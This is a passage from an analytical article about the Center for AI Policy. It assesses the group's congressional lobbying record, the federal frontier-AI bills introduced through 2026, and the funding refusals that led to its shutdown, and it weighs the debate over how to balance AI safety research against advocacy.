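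Green-Lowe was proudest of CAIP's support for what he called the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, apparently the bill that Kraus lists as the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act. It would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are, so that terrorists could not use AI to design a bioweapon and then order the parts by mail. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP was the only organization listed as an endorser, which appalled him. This is a good argument that CAIP did work others neglected, but it is weaker evidence of influence because the bill failed. Williams cited research finding that bills with more endorsements attract more cosponsors, but popular bills would attract more of both even if endorsements had no effect.

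CAIP also surveyed candidates in the 2024 elections and published its endorsements of two of them on October 30. One was Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, who later wrote to AI chief executives asking whether they had kept their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the survey's language. He did not quote the matching passages, and anyone writing about those commitments would probably use some of the same words. Kean had also pledged to promote AI safety before CAIP endorsed him, so he may have needed little prompting to write the letter.

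The fate of the fifteen proposals for the defense and spending bills is harder to trace. Green-Lowe wrote that several offices had invited CAIP to submit them, which is a better sign than if CAIP had sent them unasked. But he was writing in May 2025, months before Congress finished its defense bill, and he did not list the proposals. Because they are unpublished, nobody can match them to clauses in the final law.

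His most impressive claim is that three offices of fairly senior members accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, none of which passed. The edits included giving a safety office more power, protecting the financial independence of safety officials and assigning new duties to an agency that could carry them out. These details are specific enough to be believable, and changing a bill's text is a lobbyist's job. But without the names of the offices, nobody can compare the drafts to check the claim.

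### The lobbying disclosures

The disclosures confirm that CAIP was as open about its purpose as it said. Legis1 found that nearly all of them described the same aim, "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". Only one named a bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023. Such filings identify the chamber or agency a group lobbied but not the offices, so they cannot confirm Green-Lowe's account of his meetings.

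The lobbying disclosures are also an imprecise measure of CAIP's spending. Legis1 gives a total of $483,720 for the whole organization but attributes $531,720 to Forscey alone, possibly because it included filings from another employer. The total is approximate until someone recalculates it from the Senate's records. Even a correct total would understate what the lobbying cost. Green-Lowe told a reader that disclosed figures cover only lobbyists' salaries, and that the researchers, support staff and media campaigns behind them typically bring the real cost to at least three to ten times as much. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten.

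### How Congress wrote about the danger

In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force published the chamber's main report on AI. CAIP complained in *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) that the word "catastrophic" appears only once in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote. This fits Green-Lowe's complaint about the dismissive footnotes on existential risk, but counting one word is a crude measure. A report can discuss biological weapons at length without calling them catastrophic, and Green-Lowe acknowledged that Congress's reports included very broad warnings about terrorists and rogue states using AI to develop weapons.

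That same month, five senators led by Mitt Romney wrote about the danger much more plainly when they introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Senator Hassan's office warned in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* of risks that "could have catastrophic effects" and of enemies using AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. CAIP endorsed the bill, but Green-Lowe objected that it did nothing about AI systems that act against human intentions. So at least some members of Congress were willing to use CAIP's language about catastrophe in 2024, as long as they were describing catastrophes caused by human enemies.

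### The federal bills of 2026

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force, introduced a much stronger measure in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would establish federal oversight of the most advanced AI systems. The July version applied to developers who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any substantial later modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That is a hundred times the lower threshold in CAIP's 2024 edition.

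The FRONTIER Act relies on private examiners, as CAIP's 2025 edition did, but gives them a different job. According to Policy Gradients, each very large developer would write its own safety framework. A licensed private organization would judge whether the framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the company was following it. CAIP wanted an auditor to certify the safeguards before each release and a government office to decide whether the release could go ahead.

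The July version gave the Secretary of Commerce broader emergency powers. The Secretary could suspend a model's training and its use inside the company as well as its deployment, which would cover the period before CAIP's audit. But the bill included little about the office that would administer it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the position of under secretary for AI security rests on one line in the definitions section, although the holder would have to write the rules for company frameworks and license the private examiners.

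By December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two competing proposals had appeared. Transformer (December 2026) reported that all three would place a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the core of CAIP's bill because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, covers liability, which was also an interest of CAIP's, and would hold developers responsible when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas CAIP had moved toward private auditors to win over Republicans.

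These bills may not have grown out of CAIP's work. Obernolte at least knew of the group, which had endorsed his H.R. 9497 in 2024, but *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the FRONTIER Act to GAAIA, a larger bill from which its sponsors removed sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and does not mention CAIP as a source. The general ideas were also circulating before CAIP published anything. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had released a one-page framework for AI legislation in September 2023, and Romney's group published its own in April 2024, the same month that CAIP announced its first edition.

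Distinctive wording shared by CAIP's bill and a later one would be better evidence of CAIP's influence than a shared interest in audits. An office that borrowed a passage might well not credit CAIP, because CAIP had said on its model legislation page that offices could use the text without its name.

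## Why CAIP shut down

When Green-Lowe appealed to the public for money in May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 in cash. Its minimum budget was $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, with more than 90 percent going to salaries and health insurance. Without new donations, he would have to lay everyone off at the end of the month.

CAIP's income had fallen by more than half since 2024, when several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took him about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one. He denied that the shortfall was a planning failure, saying the size of the team had looked conservative at the time. But CAIP had no guaranteed income for the following year, and its donors could stop giving at short notice.

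He also saw no sensible way to shrink CAIP. Its two lobbyists needed support from policy experts, organizers and a press officer. When he offered lower salaries in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems". But CAIP had managed with five or fewer employees for most of its first year, so a smaller and weaker version was possible.

### Who declined

Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned CAIP down:

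- Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, since renamed Coefficient Giving
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors
- Macroscopic Ventures
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- Manifund, a platform that collects donations for individual projects
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- the blogger Scott Alexander
- the donor JueYan Zhang

Manifund's inclusion is odd, because someone from Manifund replied publicly that it had not spoken with CAIP before and was happy to pass grants on to CAIP. Manifund offered at least $50,000 of its limited budget for 501(c)(4) groups if donors gave CAIP that much through its platform.

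The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP, and Williams credited it with several bets on CAIP and similar groups. By 2025 it was limiting its grants to 501(c)(4)s. Green-Lowe later quoted two of the fund's recommenders, who advise it on grants, on why they had passed over CAIP. One said there were more excellent US policy groups than the fund could support.

In August 2026, the Center for AI Policy's website still listed the student network and bill review service that were supposed to continue after the closure. It gave an email address for each but nothing dated to show that either was active. The website is weak evidence of their status because it also still invited people to join the team and had placeholder Latin text as the answer to one of its frequently asked questions.

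### What the funders told Green-Lowe

In his May appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that none of the funders had shared a specific criticism. They had said that other groups looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against CAIP.

The emails he published in June give more detail. Open Philanthropy had made its decision by April. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes". It thought the lobbying record was stronger than it had first believed, but not enough to earn one of the few grants it could recommend for a 501(c)(4). It also wrote that several advocacy groups were now doing great work and that there weren't enough donors for all of them.

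Open Philanthropy in effect told CAIP that it was good at drafting policy, which an ordinary charity could do, and less good at the political work that justified its tax status. That is a specific and serious criticism of a lobbying group, but Open Philanthropy gave no example of a political mistake and did not say how strong a record would have been enough.

Other funders had different objections. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that Longview's donors had better options. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was publicly conflating unreliable AI with AI that deceives people and kills everyone, and that it would give up an honest message to gain influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had been open about extinction, but got no direct reply. Another manager at the fund, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, found political advocacy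 unpromising in general and CAIP's results disappointing. He offered to write up his objections but never did.

Some of these judgments may not have been independent. One recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", and Macroscopic Ventures also said it consulted advisers. If the funders asked the same few people in Washington, their refusals reflect fewer than eight separate opinions.

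### Missing criteria

Green-Lowe thought clear written criteria would have prevented much of this. He had run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties for five years, with judges scoring each application against a published list. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to score advocacy groups on similar criteria, such as meetings, press coverage and edits to bills. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought CAIP should have edited for $2 million. He also said that if he had known the donors' expectations in 2023, he might have turned the job down.

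Open Philanthropy publishes six considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and strategic judgment, but it weighs them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund has its managers score each application from -5 to +5 and funds those whose average is high enough. Green-Lowe objected that this scoring only turns a personal impression into a number.

One grantmaker defended the vagueness by arguing that groups would try to raise their scores, for example by holding many meetings with unimportant staffers. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total if it explained why. AI safety grantmaking also differs in practice from county grantmaking. Hazell (2026) explains in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the job includes creating new grants, for instance by recruiting founders, as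 well as judging applications.

With written criteria, Green-Lowe would probably have known sooner where he stood. It is less clear whether they would have saved CAIP, since it could point to many meetings but no enacted law.

### Larsen's departure

Larsen left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after founding CAIP. Green-Lowe reports that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, which he believed would be soon. Green-Lowe adds that Larsen wanted to do research, long-form writing and forecasting, which did not fit CAIP's daily needs. Larsen might explain his departure differently.

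A commenter on the appeal guessed that donors had given money because they knew and trusted Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety. Green-Lowe came to agree. He wrote that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had given this far too much weight. But two of the three reasons he had given earlier were about whether CAIP could succeed, which a donor would want to know. Green-Lowe thought CAIP would most likely fail, but that it was worth funding because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is very valuable.

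The departure also doesn't explain the timing very well. Green-Lowe described fundraising as easy in 2024, and funding dried up in 2025. Perhaps the news took time to matter, since a donor who has already given may not reconsider until asked again.

Around CAIP's launch, Larsen wrote that the project might do harm if it clashed with other groups, blundered politically or made AI a more partisan issue. He had consulted many people in AI governance beforehand, and some of the senior ones were "bearish" about the project, partly for these reasons.

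### CAIP's own mistakes

Williams gave more weight to what CAIP had done wrong. Several people told him that its biggest mistake was hiring too quickly, which put employees in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in important skills such as technical expertise. CAIP reorganized, but some people remained in the wrong jobs. It also lacked a clear direction, and disagreements about how to pursue its mission contributed to two founding team members leaving early. Williams said he wouldn't blame a funder for counting that against it.

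People familiar with the funding world told Williams that these faults mattered more than any general reluctance to fund advocacy, and he came to think CAIP's mistakes had played a somewhat larger part than he had believed. His informants are anonymous, and some may have had reason to prefer to blame CAIP rather than funders. But Williams had worked at CAIP and wanted someone to start a successor, so he had little to gain by agreeing with them. None of the informants argued that CAIP had done more harm than good.

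Parts of Green-Lowe's account support the criticism. He wrote that in 2024 he was hiring suitable people as fast as he could find them, and he had no formal leadership experience before he took over. He presented the group's turnover as an obstacle it had overcome, but a funder could reasonably have seen it as a sign of poor management.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe's broader explanation was that the whole field favored research, and he made two counts to support it. For the first, he used the websites of organizations working on AI governance in the United States, and sometimes LinkedIn, to classify people mostly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, along with those who had that title, and people in government relations, communications and similar jobs as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to the work of their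 organization. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

He did not publish the list because some organizations prefer not to be identified with AI safety, but he offered to consider showing it to people with a specific concern. He left CAIP's ten employees out of the count because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 employees of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to about 4.0. He calculated that if researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, the ratio is still almost three to one.

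Counting people by job title is a bigger problem. As a research fellow, Williams would have counted as a researcher, but CAIP gave his reports to staffers at its briefings to persuade them. Some other policy analysts presumably do similar work. Even so, Williams thought the true ratio was closer to five to one.

For the second count, Green-Lowe looked at the backgrounds of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases, ten people with a little political experience and 15 whose background was mainly in research. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15 percent of one, which gave the equivalent of five political experts. After similar adjustments to the number of researchers, he had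 the equivalent of 19, or almost four for each political expert.

This count depends heavily on the five borderline cases, which include jobs at Longview that were still vacant. The ratio of researchers to political experts ranges from about 2.2 to one if all five are counted as political experts to 8.6 to one if all five are counted as researchers. Green-Lowe also treated recent graduates as researchers and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. Otherwise, the coverage of his census looks reasonable, since it has 31 entries and Hazell later estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Researchers outnumber political experts under any of these assumptions, but that doesn't show that their backgrounds caused them to reject CAIP.

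### How much research is too much?

Neither count establishes the right ratio. Green-Lowe argued that research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. A surveyor who is very useful to a crew of a thousand builders would be nearly useless to a crew of two. He thought most AI governance papers were even further from being useful to advocates, because someone would have to turn their general ideas into a specific proposal and then a bill before a lobbyist could take it to Congress.

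The fifth post of *An Activist View of AI Governance* lists eleven such ideas that nobody was promoting. One commenter replied that a healthy field should study many more policies than it promotes, because some that look promising turn out to be useless or harmful. After a quick look at the eleven, the commenter thought that three were clearly good, a fourth was good but less urgent, and others might do harm. Requiring AI companies to buy insurance, for example, could make them more careless.

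Green-Lowe accepted that the field might propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts as legislation. He objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on proposing them, because having an idea should be quick and drafting a bill is slow. This is a good argument if researchers are mainly producing ideas, but a weaker one if they are working out which ideas would backfire, since that can easily take longer than drafting.

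### The case for caution

Funders had reasons to be more careful with advocacy than with research. Bad advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan cause, help pass a harmful law or use up time that lawmakers would have given to a better group, while a bad research paper usually just wastes money.

Williams thought people overstated the danger of using up lawmakers' time. Representative Foster attended other AI safety events after CAIP's exhibition, which suggests that one group can make lawmakers more interested in the others. Williams took polarization more seriously, but thought AI would become a political issue whether or not safety advocates took part, and CAIP had deliberately built relationships with both parties. For people who feared a bad law, he suggested including an expiration date. That fear is a particular problem for CAIP's case because Green-Lowe chose Congress partly for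 the durability of its laws, which would also make a bad law hard to undo.

Money for lobbying was also scarce. Williams roughly estimated that 2.5 percent of AI safety funding, or about $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. CAIP's minimum budget would have taken 8 percent of that.

Ordinary donors had a separate reason to hesitate. One commenter on the appeal argued that large funders usually know more than the public and have strong incentives not to criticize a group openly, so when all of them decline to fund it, an outsider should suspect they have a good reason. The commenter also doubted that legal limits on political giving fully explained the refusals, since funders who liked CAIP could have recommended it privately to donors not bound by those limits, or praised it publicly, as one funder had done for another organization.

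Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgment if one of them had named people CAIP had offended or explained why its proposals were unrealistic. At least one reader looked at the same evidence and gave CAIP $10,000. That reader thought CAIP was probably the best use of extra money, but had not reviewed the field since 2024.

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticisms to the five large funders before publishing them. Several funders corrected factual errors, but he wrote that none answered his main complaint. One grant manager warned that publicizing it might make it harder to recruit the political experts Green-Lowe wanted the funders to hire. Open Philanthropy had already hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after rejecting CAIP, and Longview was advertising for an AI policy specialist that June.

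### The argument in 2026

The case for advocacy had more support a year later. In a survey at a February 2026 summit, AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. Charbel, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, cited the survey in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). The paper argues that good safety practices already exist, but governments don't enforce them because few policymakers believe in the danger. Charbel used Green-Lowe's ratio of 3.6 researchers to one advocate and proposed moving to equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. He disclosed that CeSIA does advocacy itself.

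Charbel didn't know why funders had rejected CAIP, whose strategy had seemed sound to him, but he acknowledged that they might have had good reasons. He asked funders to stop treating overlap between advocacy groups as a reason not to fund one, because policymakers come to believe a warning when they hear it repeatedly from independent people. Open Philanthropy had turned CAIP down partly because the number of good advocacy groups was growing, but by his reasoning those groups would have made CAIP more useful.

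The experiment he cited as evidence for repetition also shows how little a single meeting can achieve. In it, ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion researchers have tested, shifted people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He expected almost nothing from one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff.

Charbel answered the fear of backfire by saying that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed, but both could still get worse. He thought the disagreement over the danger of locking in a bad law came down to the odds of catastrophe. If the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is much riskier than passing an imperfect law, but someone who thinks the chance is tiny has no reason to agree.

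He still wanted some kinds of research, including studies of how to convince people. A professional policy advocate who commented on *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* agreed with most of it but emphasized these studies more, because some messages backfire with some audiences. The commenter had worked in corporate lobbying, where detailed data on audiences affected when and how companies took up an issue.

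The same commenter described a randomized trial in which Social Change Lab tested how warnings about eleven harms from AI affected about 3,500 people. Job loss was the harm people most often raised themselves, but warnings about it were among the least effective at making them willing to act. Warnings about extinction resonated least of all. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did, possibly because it helped them picture how a catastrophe could happen. The trial measured what the public said they would do, so its results may not apply to the staffers CAIP was trying to persuade.
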